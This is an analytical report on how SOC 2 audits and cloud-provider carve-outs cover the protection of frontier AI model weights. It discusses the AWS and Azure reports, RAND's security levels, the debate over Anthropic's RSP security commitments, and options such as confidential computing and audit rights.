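The provider's report supplies P only if the auditor tested the controls that the developer assumed. The match is probably good for buildings and disks. AWS writes that it keeps production storage media under its control until it has securely decommissioned them, using techniques from a US government standard. This is close to what METR assumed when it listed hardware destruction as one of its two CSOCs.

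AWS also says that its employees have no tools for extracting customers' encryption keys from the hardware modules of its key service, and that changing the modules' software requires more than one person.

It is less clear whether AWS covers some other controls a frontier developer would need. Software on each EC2 server isolates one customer's memory and processor from another's, and controls access to "network, storage, and other devices". GPUs are presumably among the other devices, but AWS doesn't mention clearing a GPU's memory before the next customer uses it. The full SOC 2 report may cover this.

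When AWS responds to a possible break-in, it investigates, its security and legal teams decide whether there has been a notifiable breach under its contracts or the law, and it then tells affected customers. A developer could easily assume more than this, such as that AWS will report any intrusion affecting its servers within a day. Data breach laws mostly cover personal information, which model weights are not meant to be, so whether and how soon the developer hears about a suspected theft of weights would depend largely on its contract.

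The two reports may not cover the same categories either. In the 2023–24 Azure report, Deloitte applied four of the AICPA's categories to Azure as a whole but only security and availability to Microsoft's data centers. Guards and disk destruction still come under security, through its common criteria, which limits the effect of the mismatch. But a developer that had assigned a CSOC to a confidentiality criterion, such as the one on disposing of confidential information, wouldn't find that criterion tested at the data centers.

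Checking all this takes time. Azure's 2023–24 report runs to more than 300 pages, and Secureframe's *Learning from the AWS SOC 2 Report* puts AWS's at 185. In June 2026 AWS began offering its reports in a machine-readable format (AWS, *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available*, 2026). A developer could use it to find relevant controls quickly and notice when AWS changed one. But a person still has to judge whether a one-sentence CSOC in the developer's report means the same thing as a specific control in AWS's.

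#### Suppliers behind the provider

The provider may have carved out its own suppliers. Prog Leasing, for example, carved out the data center company Flexential. Flexential's SOC 3 report for the year to October 2023 in turn lists Equinix as a subservice organization, because Equinix houses the equipment for Flexential's European cloud services. A customer who relied on those services would need evidence about Equinix too.

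If a cloud provider's report carves out the landlord of a building that holds model weights, it supports only "if L, then P" for the controls that depend on the building, where L means that the landlord's controls worked. Combined with the developer's "if P, then G", this gives "if L, then G". The reader then relies on an assumption about the landlord instead of one about the provider, and the developer's report may not mention the landlord.

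Microsoft's 2023–24 report gives "N/A" for subservice providers, yet it describes Azure as running on "Microsoft and third-party managed datacenters". At least two explanations could reconcile these statements. Microsoft's own staff may operate every control that matters inside the outside companies' buildings, which would make those companies ordinary vendors. Or Deloitte may have tested the guards and locks at those buildings as part of Azure's system. Either would be better for the reader than a carve-out, but "N/A" alone doesn't show which is correct.

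CoreWeave leases data center space from colocation companies and requires them to follow SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, throughout their contracts. Customers need CoreWeave's full SOC 2 report to see whether its auditor examined those data centers.

### The controls left to the developer

The provider's auditor also assumes that customers configure their own services correctly. AWS's firewall for EC2, for example, blocks all incoming traffic until the customer opens a port. If a developer opens the wrong port, the weights are exposed even though AWS's controls worked.

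The developer's auditor can test these settings because they are the developer's own controls. It is harder to make sure that somebody has compared the two lists. In its public SOC 3 report, AWS refers readers to its website and customer agreement for customers' responsibilities. Microsoft puts them at the end of its SOC report. The final section of the 2023–24 edition contains other information from management, on which Deloitte expressed no opinion. If the responsibilities are in that section, customers are relying on Microsoft alone for a complete list.

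#### A control that both companies leave to the other

A control can be missing even when the developer's and the cloud provider's SOC 2 reports are both clean. Suppose a developer finishes a training run on AWS and deletes the storage volumes that held its checkpoints. It has promised a partner that it will overwrite discarded weights by a particular method before releasing the storage, and its SOC 2 report lists the overwriting as a complementary subservice organization control (CSOC) at AWS.

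The scenario is invented, but AWS's side of it comes from its 2023–24 report. AWS writes that it wipes these volumes before anyone reuses them. Customers whose procedures require a specific method can do their own wipe before they delete the volume. The developer in the scenario relies on AWS for that wipe, but AWS leaves it to the developer.

AWS's auditor would test the ordinary wiping and find that it works. The developer's auditor would treat the special method as AWS's responsibility and not test it. Both reports would be free of exceptions even though neither company had overwritten the weights as promised.

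In this case the damage would probably be small, because AWS makes deleted content inaccessible and keeps the disks until it has decommissioned them, and a careful developer would have encrypted the volumes. The same mistake could be much worse if the missing control were, say, approval of remote access to a server's memory. An employee who compared the developer's CSOCs with AWS's instructions to customers would catch the mistake, but readers can't learn from the auditor's letters how carefully anyone made that comparison.

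### Access to both reports

A large customer has a good chance of getting both the AI company's SOC 2 report and the cloud provider's. On the cover of its 2023–24 Azure report, Microsoft allows companies that build services on Azure to share the report with their own customers and prospective customers. These companies must explain in writing what Microsoft does for the service, record everyone who receives the report, and give that record to Microsoft or Deloitte on request. Under those terms, OpenAI could give a bank the Azure report along with its own.

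Salesforce already shares cloud providers' reports on its compliance website. To read the AWS report there, people must accept terms that also bind their employer, and Salesforce warns those without the authority to agree not to proceed. The copies can be old. Salesforce last updated its entry for the Azure OpenAI report on 7 November 2025, more than seven months after the end of the period the report covers.

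Opening an AWS account is easy, so a researcher could probably obtain AWS's SOC 2 report, but AWS's non-disclosure agreement would prevent them from freely publishing its contents. CoreWeave also requires one.

Anyone can download the SOC 3 reports for AWS and Azure, while Google Cloud has customers request its reports through an online tool. SOC 3 reports help establish which services, sites and dates an audit covered, but they omit the auditor's tests, so they are a poor basis for matching one company's assumptions to another's controls. A reader with only the public reports can find reasons to doubt the defense of the carve-out but can't confirm that defense.

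### How far the defense holds

- **Services and sites:** This premise is sound for ordinary rented machines in established regions. It is doubtful for new chips, new sites, equipment in customers' buildings and models that the provider sells itself.
- **Period:** It is often false on the day the developer's auditor signs, and becomes true some months later for readers who obtain the provider's next report.
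- **Assumed controls:** The match is likely for guards and disks, except where a landlord does the work and the provider has carved it out. For GPU memory and notice of break-ins, readers need the full report.
- **Controls left to the developer:** The developer's auditor can test these, so this is the easiest premise to establish. It still requires someone to compare the two companies' lists.
- **Access:** Large customers can usually obtain both reports. Most people in policy can't.

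For a bank that mainly worries about its own documents, this is a fairly good defense. Most of the doubtful cases involve new hardware, new sites and the models themselves, which matter more to someone worried about the theft of a frontier model.

Even when all five premises are true, P rests on a clean opinion about the provider, and a provider can receive a clean opinion despite a serious intrusion. During the period of the 2023–24 Azure report, Microsoft was dealing with attacks by Midnight Blizzard, a state-sponsored group that had stolen passwords and other secrets and used them to enter source code repositories, databases and applications. Microsoft acknowledged that some of the stolen material was relevant to the report. It told Deloitte that it had replaced or otherwise dealt with the passwords and secrets, and that the attackers couldn't use their access to the code to change live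 systems.

Deloitte inspected Microsoft's lists of the affected systems and found nothing to contradict this account. It gave a clean opinion, with three exceptions in its tests, and described the attacks in a separate paragraph, so readers of the full report could weigh the incident for themselves. But a developer whose staff recorded only "clean opinion, three exceptions" in their annual review of Azure would have missed the information most relevant to whether a foreign government could steal its weights.

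## What stays unexamined when model weights sit on a hyperscaler

A reader with clean reports from both the developer and the cloud provider still has to work out which protections of the weights an auditor examined. One way is to trace a weight file through the provider's machines and check, for each protection along the way, whether the developer's auditor examined it, only the provider's auditor did, or neither did as far as public documents show. A protection that no public document covers may still be excellent, and a restricted report may contain tests of it, but an outsider can't know.

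Suppose a developer runs its trained model on servers rented from a hyperscaler and carves the hyperscaler out of its SOC 2 report. Assume also that the developer has put this system in scope and made a commitment that covers the weights, though real developers may have done neither.

### From the disk to the chip

The developer first encrypts the weights and saves them in the cloud provider's storage service. Customers usually choose a region, and the provider chooses the building. The developer's auditor therefore has no particular room to inspect, and the provider's auditor checks the guards, locks and shredders. The AWS and Azure reports both cover these physical controls, so physical security is probably the least worrying layer in established regions.

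The developer's engineers have accounts that can read the model weights, and the developer's auditor can examine how it grants and reviews those accounts. Anthropic (2026), on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, lists security controls that it planned in October 2024. Engineers would need a colleague's approval to access weights, and their access would be temporary and carry as few permissions as possible. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weight files as traps for intruders, audit its cloud settings and sweep its premises for listening devices. An auditor could test any of these controls, but none of them concerns the cloud provider's staff.

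The cloud provider's engineers maintain the servers, storage and network used to host model weights. Under CC6.1 and CC6.3, the provider's auditor has to examine how the provider controls these engineers' access. Public documents don't show how many of the engineers could reach the servers that hold a particular developer's weights.

The auditor's tests also have limits. An auditor might sample logins and check that a manager approved each one, which could catch an engineer acting alone. But if a senior manager wants the data, the login will have the required approval. The same management also signs the assertion that the controls worked.

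A server has to decrypt the weights before the model can run. The developer sets the rules on which accounts and machines may use the key, and its auditor can examine those rules. The cloud provider may store the key in its own hardware, and it runs the login system that checks whether a request comes from an approved machine, so examining the hardware and the login system falls to the provider's auditor. An attacker who can pass as an approved machine does not need to steal the key, because the provider will decrypt the weights on request.

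In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organizations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report judged the intrusion preventable. The customers had done nothing wrong, since Microsoft's systems accepted the forged credentials as genuine.

The server then loads the decrypted weights into main memory and passes them to GPU memory. If other customers share the server, the host's software keeps them apart, and the provider's auditor examines that software. Sharing matters less for a large model, because a one-terabyte model would fill nearly all of the 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory on a server with eight 141-gigabyte GPUs. The risk is greater when the developer gives the server back and another customer rents it. AWS's public report doesn't mention clearing GPU memory, so outsiders can't tell whether an auditor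 has tested it.

Every GPU runs firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip, beneath the software the developer installs. A typical server also contains a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets the host's staff restart the machine or install new firmware even when the main processor is off. The host connects these controllers to a management network that customers normally can't see. Someone who got into that network might be able to install altered firmware on many servers, and the developer's logs might not show it.

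The developer's auditor can't test any of this. The cloud provider's auditor has to examine how the provider approves changes to its systems and restricts access to its networks, but public documents don't show whether the tests included accelerator firmware or the management controllers. The firmware also comes from another company, the chipmaker. A provider that treats Nvidia as an ordinary vendor has to monitor it, but the provider's auditor has no obvious reason to examine how Nvidia protects the keys that sign its updates.

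Training leaves behind checkpoints of the weights, and the developer may also keep older versions, spare copies in a second region and test copies on other clusters. The developer's auditor can examine the rules for storing and deleting these copies if the accounts that hold them are in scope. But a SOC 2 description doesn't have to list every copy, and the auditor could miss a checkpoint that a researcher left in an account outside the system boundary. The provider's auditor would have examined the storage service, but not what was in the account.

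A cloud company that sells the model through its own service holds additional copies of the weights. Its own SOC 2 report should cover those copies, but outsiders can't confirm that the reports on Bedrock and Azure OpenAI do.

A customer may not know which company's copy of a model answered a question. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that Microsoft made OpenAI a subprocessor for some of its Copilot services in June 2026. Some Copilot requests can therefore run on infrastructure that OpenAI operates, although Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service remains the default. Microsoft has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. If a customer asks Copilot the same question twice, the answers could come from copies of a model in two companies' systems, covered by different SOC 2 reports.

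The table sorts these protections, and "Unknown" marks what outsiders can't determine from public documents. The provider entries draw mainly on the AWS and Azure reports for 2023–24 and assume an established region.

| Protection of the weights | Did the developer's auditor examine it? | Did the provider's auditor examine it? | What outsiders can't determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and disposal of drives | No | Yes | Which buildings hold the weights, and who guards the leased ones |
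| Access by the developer's administrators | Yes | No | How many people can read the weights |
| Access by the host's administrators | No | Yes | How many people can reach the servers in question |
| Rules on who may use the encryption key | Yes | No | Which accounts and machines the rules allow |
| The host's key service and login system | No | Yes | Whether they would withstand a state's hackers |
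| Isolation of processors and main memory | No | Yes | Whether the developer shares servers at all |
| Clearing of GPU memory | No | Unknown | Whether the host does it between customers |
| Accelerator firmware and management networks | No | Unknown | Who can install firmware, and who checks it |
| Backups and old checkpoints | Yes, for accounts in scope | Yes, for the storage service | How many copies exist, and where |
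| Copies held for resale | No | Unknown | Whether the seller's commitments include the weights |

For ordinary rented machines, either the developer's auditor or the cloud provider's has examined most of these protections, so a "carve-out" leaves less unexamined than the term might suggest. The unknowns concern accelerators and resale. Both matter for theft, because the weights are decrypted on the accelerators and a copy held for resale is outside the developer's direct control.

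### Commitments about customers' data

A "yes" in the table means only that an auditor compared a control with the company's commitments and the criteria, and those commitments may have nothing to do with weights. In OpenAI's SOC 3 report for late 2022, for example, the commitments concerned customers' data. The auditor could still have given a clean opinion if OpenAI's controls had been good enough to protect customers' prompts but too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights. OpenAI still emphasizes customers' data today, presenting its portal as a way for customers to feel confident "in our ability to protect your data".

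A company can protect customers' data partly by deleting it, but weights need other protection because the company has to keep them for as long as it sells the model. Anthropic, for example, is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report.

A single failure can also do much more damage. If a host's engineer opens one customer's storage folder without permission, most customers lose nothing, but if the folder holds a frontier model, an engineer who copies it has the whole model. An auditor who finds one unapproved login in a sample of 25 will list it as an exception and might reasonably conclude that the host kept its commitments overall, while someone responsible for model weights would want to know whose folder was opened.

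AWS's commitments on customer content cover weights that a developer stores in its own account. But AWS makes those commitments to customers in general, and its auditor judges the controls against them. The auditor doesn't assess whether the controls would stop an attacker willing to spend millions of dollars to steal one file.

### Which attackers make the host matter

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the US research organization RAND, is the standard reference on this question. It warns that adequate security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". It sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3, for instance, can probably stop an OC3 attacker. The first two columns below summarize RAND's attacker levels, and the third is an inference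 about what each level means for a rented data center.

| Level | RAND's attacker | Where the host comes in |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One capable amateur, with several days and up to $1,000 | Hardly at all, since the developer's own mistakes are easier to exploit |
| OC2 | One professional, with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Little, unless the host has left an obvious hole |
| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | A criminal group could bribe a technician, or a technician could act alone |
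| OC4 | About 100 people, with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | The attacker could break into the host's own systems or recruit its staff |
| OC5 | About 1,000 people, with years of work and up to $1 billion | The attacker could tamper with firmware or hardware before it reaches the data center |

At the lower two levels, a hyperscaler's ordinary security is probably as good as anything the developer could build. A thief at that level would do better to trick one of the developer's employees into giving up a password, and the developer's auditor can examine the defenses against that. The host starts to matter at OC3, because of insiders, and from OC4 upward it is an obvious target itself. Midnight Blizzard's attacks on Microsoft show that governments do attack hosts.

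The trust services criteria don't specify an attacker, so a SOC 2 report doesn't place a company at any of RAND's security levels. A clean opinion is compatible with SL2 but isn't evidence of SL4.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company designed its current protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or governments that string together previously unknown software flaws. It adds that no frontier developer can currently stop attackers of that kind.

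Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse. Attackers will have better tools as models improve. The more tightly Anthropic restricts misuse of the models it sells, the more attractive stolen weights become, since a thief can run them without safeguards. New computing capacity also keeps coming from providers whose security varies in maturity. If Anthropic carves out all its hosts, readers can't see these differences in its SOC 2 report.

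### The argument that weights are only as secure as their host

Some people argue that a model's weights can never be more secure than the company that hosts them, because a thief can get in through either the developer or the host. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the weights through the host, the overall chance of theft is at least 10%. Cutting the risk on the developer's side from 5% to 1% still helps, but it can't bring the total below 10%.

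This is true only if a thief who controls the host's machines gets usable weights. The thief wouldn't get them from an encrypted backup whose key the host doesn't have, but normally would from a model in use, unless the hardware can hide the weights even from the host.

The argument also doesn't show that developers should leave the cloud. A developer that builds its own data center still has to manage the risks from guards, technicians and firmware, and a hyperscaler may well manage them better.

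#### The case against Anthropic

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, applied this reasoning to Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic had promised in its RSP to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" once a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that it first applied to Claude Opus 4. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued as follows:

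1. The attackers Anthropic promised to stop include corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. The exceptions in the policy don't cover these companies. One is for sophisticated insiders, which Habryka took to mean people who work at Anthropic. Another is for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and he thought that a list long enough to include Amazon and Google would run to many more than ten.
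3. All three companies hold copies of Claude in many ordinary data centers.
4. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of them would have almost unlimited physical access to a server that runs Claude.
5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. He thought its security promises had been unrealistically ambitious from the start, and he didn't call its choice of hosts especially reckless.

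The third premise is an inference from the many cloud regions where customers can use Claude. It is reasonable, but a cloud company can accept a request in one region and answer it from another, so fewer sites could hold the weights than the list of regions suggests. The number of sites is one of the facts a full system description might include.

On the fourth premise, Habryka pointed out that a team with executive support could alter access logs or quietly redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in the data centers or access logs that the host couldn't tamper with. Even if it had them, Anthropic would have trouble confirming that the servers were where the host claimed.

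SOC 2 reports can do little to rule out a conspiracy within the cloud provider's management, because the provider's auditor relies partly on records and representations from that management, which are least reliable when managers are conspiring.

The fifth premise is technical. Habryka cited a paper in which Anthropic described the protections data centers would need against physical attacks, and he believed most of those protections were not yet standard practice. A commenter replied that AWS designs its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data. Neither company's SOC 2 report will probably settle this disagreement about hardware for an outsider.

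Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the attack, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider a theft worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Both estimates are one person's guesses, and the second seems high, since a cloud company that stole from one customer could lose many of the others.

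A government that recruited or coerced a manager at the host could also use the access described in the last three premises, and it would care much less about the host's reputation than a hostile executive would. Habryka's argument may therefore be more useful as a description of how a state would carry out the theft than as a prediction about Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

#### Anthropic's replies

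Two people from Anthropic answered in the comments. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic had extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added in a brief message that a May 2025 revision of the policy dealt with the post's concerns.

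In that revision, which it called minor, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the ASL-3 security standard covers, where before it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Whether the standard covers theft by an AWS technician may therefore depend on whether that technician counts as an insider.

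Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought the revision put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He argued that people with authorized access form a natural category regardless of who employs them, because they are hard to defend against for the same reasons. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. For models at that level, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought that threat called for security against opportunistic thieves.

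Habryka replied that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insider" that way. He estimated that the broad definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and other readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disagreed and said that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those at other companies. Another commenter searched RAND's report for the word and found that it nearly always referred to employees, although one passage gave company employees only as an example.

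Karnofsky later narrowed his position, saying he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He counted a partner's staff with access only to the machines among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, but said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

On that reading, Anthropic's promise depends directly on whether the provider's controls work. Anthropic may have good private evidence that they do, since a customer of its size can ask for much more than a SOC 2 report. Outsiders have Clinton's statement and Karnofsky's impression, which aren't enough to conclude that Anthropic kept its promise. Habryka's inferences are too indirect to conclude that Anthropic broke it.

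People at partner companies sometimes misuse their position. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that in April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model remained reachable for about two weeks. The contractors didn't reach any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

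### What developers promise about other companies' machines

The version of the RSP in dispute had a clause about hosts. As quoted in the comments on Habryka's post, it required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in "a third-party partner's environment that may have a different set of safeguards". That document would be very useful to readers of a carved-out report, but the quoted clause didn't require Anthropic to publish it.

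Anthropic rewrote the policy three months after the exchange. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has no clause on third-party environments and doesn't define "insider". Anthropic had found specific lists of required controls too rigid, and now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about its risks. The closest provision to the old clause has the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, review major contracts such as deployment partnerships for consistency with the policy.

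Under version 3.0, Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but this review doesn't check whether the procedures worked. In some circumstances, separate external reviewers assess its Risk Reports and see nearly everything that Anthropic redacts from the public versions. They could tell the public whether Anthropic's reasoning about its hosts is sound, but they wouldn't test the hosts' controls, so their review wouldn't be direct evidence of P.

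Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The difference matters for hosting because SL4 requires a developer to withstand attackers who could target the host.

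The recommendations for models that can automate AI research also call for developers to defend against the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, but companies inside the regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models as well as host them. If they joined such a regime, Anthropic could stop treating them as potential thieves, although a spy on their staff would be as dangerous as before.

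The ten controls on weights in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as the blogger lists them, mostly guard against someone who comes in through Anthropic's own accounts and network. They include two-person approval, hardware security keys, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts and a limit on how fast data can leave. The limit can be very effective against a remote intruder. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours, which gives the security team time to notice. But a technician who walks out with a disk, or reads a server's memory through the management network, may avoid the limit. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the caveats concern the hosts.

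The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also use RAND's levels and recommend higher ones for more dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's parent company runs the data centers, so the people who would have to meet those levels at the host mostly work for the same group. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires security safeguards for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. When OpenAI places such a model with an outside host, it needs that host's controls in order to meet the requirement.

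## Other evidence about the cloud provider's controls

A developer that wants to know whether its cloud provider can protect model weights has options besides accountants' reports. It can run the model on hardware that prevents the provider from accessing the memory, hold the encryption keys itself, negotiate a right to inspect, or rely on a government's assessment of the provider. The table compares these options and lists published design reviews separately.

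| Evidence | Who produces it | What it covers | Who may see it | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The host's chips, which sign a statement of what they are running | The host's access to memory, and the software on the machine | The developer, and anyone it shows | Nobody has tampered with the chips |
| Keys held by the developer | The developer, whose auditor can test them | Stored copies of the weights | Readers of the developer's SOC 2 report | Something else protects the weights once decrypted |
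| Published design review | A security firm, usually hired by the provider | The design of one system | Anyone | The provider built what it described and hasn't weakened it |
| Audit under a contract | The developer, or a firm it hires | Whatever the contract allows | Usually only the parties | The host's records are honest |
| FedRAMP certification | The cloud company and, for most classes, an independent assessor | Systems that handle or affect US federal data | Federal agencies, with some information public | Protecting the data also protects the weights |
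| DORA oversight | EU financial supervisors | The provider's management of technology risk | The provider and supervisors | Work on resilience also prevents theft |

### Confidential computing

To answer a request, a server has to hold decrypted weights in memory. The company that supplies the machine can normally "read anything in host memory", according to Cohere's *Security Model*, a model developer's guide to one of its products. Confidential computing uses the chips themselves to prevent this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that works roughly as follows:

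1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in the host's storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The host starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory, so the host's operating system and administrators can't read it, and disables the debugging tools that could expose a running program.
3. The hardware measures the software by computing a hash of each part, from the startup code to the program that will load the model. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one byte.
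4. The hardware puts the hashes in a document and signs it. The document also contains a new public key, and the matching private key stays in the protected memory.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the new public key and sends it. The host carries the message but can't read it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

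The signed proof is called an attestation. If an engineer at the cloud provider added a line to the loading program to copy the weights elsewhere, the hash would change and the key service would withhold the key, so the engineer would have only an encrypted file.

The weights also have to reach the GPU, which has its own memory. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, says Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. In one arrangement, the program on the main processor encrypts the weights again for the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory. The GPU also signs a report. This report includes the GPU's firmware version, according to *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* by Phala, a company that sells confidential computing. A developer could therefore get direct evidence about a layer that public SOC documents leave unknown. But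 a frontier model needs several GPUs, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the connections between GPUs out of scope.

Attestation is stronger than an audit in that the key service can require a fresh proof every time it releases the key, whereas an auditor might check 25 logins from a whole year. But a match shows only that the machine is running the approved software. The attestation will still pass if that software has a flaw that leaks the weights.

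Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the developer and the host to be able to read the program's source code. Ideally, each could also build the program independently and get an identical file, because otherwise whoever builds it could add code that isn't in the source. Old versions are also a risk, because if the key service still accepts a retired version with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version and request the key.

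#### Physical attacks

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says that people with privileged access to the infrastructure, including data center and support staff, shouldn't be able to see the weights "through normal platform control". It also says the protection doesn't cover physical attacks, flaws in the model-serving code, or a compromised administrator of the key service.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the protected memory of Intel and AMD processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three required physical access to the server but only cheap equipment. TEE.fail also undermined attestation, including for Nvidia's GPUs. Confidential computing can therefore still depend on the host's physical security controls, which are the ones companies most often assume are in place when they use a carve-out.

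Confidential computing still makes stealing the weights considerably harder. An engineer at the host with enough access might otherwise be able to read them from another country. If the software is sound, a thief has to reach the server and tamper with it. The provider's auditor examines who can enter the building, so the provider's SOC 2 report complements confidential computing well against a remote intruder.

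The cloud provider's entry controls would help much less against the executive-backed team in Habryka's argument, which could authorize its own entry. RAND's two highest security levels require protected hardware that also resists physical attacks.

#### Who uses it

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all offer some form of confidential computing, and Azure has machines that combine protected AMD processors with Nvidia H100s. Nvidia promotes the technology to model developers and calls theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner the "biggest risk" for these developers. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the model stays encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation.

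Most of the services companies have announced are meant to protect users' prompts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, describes Google's Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's TPUs, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Google Cloud offers developers a tool that encrypts prompts so that only an attested server can read them. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted is designed to hide prompts and responses from everyone involved in running the service, including Cohere.

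Such a product doesn't necessarily show that the weights are protected. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, protecting the data and protecting the model are independent aims that need separate designs. A service could hide a bank's prompts from the host but leave the weights unencrypted in the host's storage.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about protecting weights in this way. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI said that GPUs that keep weights encrypted until they are loaded were a promising technology. Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) sets out design principles. Neither company says there that its current models run this way. The LessWrong post put the chance that both companies would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70%, but a launch would not show whether every host of a model used the same protection.

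### Keys held by the developer

Much of the protection depends on who runs the key service in step 5. The host's own service is the most convenient because it may already support attestation. But the host has physical and network access to that service, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the host could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could do much the same by editing the rule on who may use the key.

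The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud provider. The host then can't change the rules, but the developer has the difficult engineering job of securing a connection over the internet, protecting the keys and checking attestations correctly. A mistake in checking the attestations could let an altered program obtain the key.

The advantage for a SOC 2 report is that a control moves from the host to the developer (part of P becomes part of D). The developer's auditor can then test who may approve a new version of the software and compare the key service's log with the machines that were supposed to be running.

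A third option is to generate the key inside the protected environment and never let it leave. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, but it is hard to do on some current systems because they have no permanent storage.

The paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This would work better for a risky model with few users than for a chatbot that constantly needs new servers.

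On ordinary hardware, holding the encryption key protects only stored copies. Those copies are still worth guarding, because a thief can keep an encrypted file and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption.

### Outside reviews of the provider's design

AWS says it designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, so that no AWS operator can reach customers' data. It includes this guarantee in its service terms, so a customer could sue if the guarantee proved false. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders have trouble checking a claim like this.

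AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. In its 2023 report, NCC found no gaps that would compromise AWS's claims. The review is unusually useful because it is public and covers remote access by the host's engineers, which METR's list of assumed controls leaves out.

Like a type 1 report, the AWS review covers design, so it doesn't show that AWS followed the design afterward. It is also more than three years old and predates the GPU servers that now run frontier models. A developer that relies on it has to assume that AWS hasn't weakened the system since and that the claims hold for newer hardware. A new review that covered accelerators, their firmware and the management network would address several of the unknowns about model weights.

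Hazy Research points out that, to keep a computation on Azure secure from the cloud provider, the customer needs either to inspect the code the provider supplies for the virtual machine or to bring its own. A published review of the provider's code could give smaller customers some of the same assurance.

### Audit rights and dedicated clusters

A developer can also ask for a contractual right to inspect its cloud provider. EU banks have such rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires contracts for critical or important functions to let the bank or its appointed auditor inspect the technology supplier. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance. An AI developer has to negotiate comparable rights over the machines that hold its weights.

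How much a developer can learn from a contractual right to audit its cloud provider depends on the wording. A right to "review compliance documentation" may get the developer only the SOC 2 report it could already request. To learn more, it would want access to named buildings, permission to bring outside testers, and logs from the shared systems that control remote access and firmware. It would also want to visit at short notice, because a provider with a month's warning can tidy up its records.

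The developer could also hire an accountant for an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without giving an opinion. For a dedicated cluster, one check might be to match the serial number of every failed disk to a destruction record. This requires less of the host than the inclusive method, because the host's controls don't have to be included in the developer's SOC 2 description. But the developer has to choose the right checks, and disk checks that found no problems would provide no evidence about firmware.

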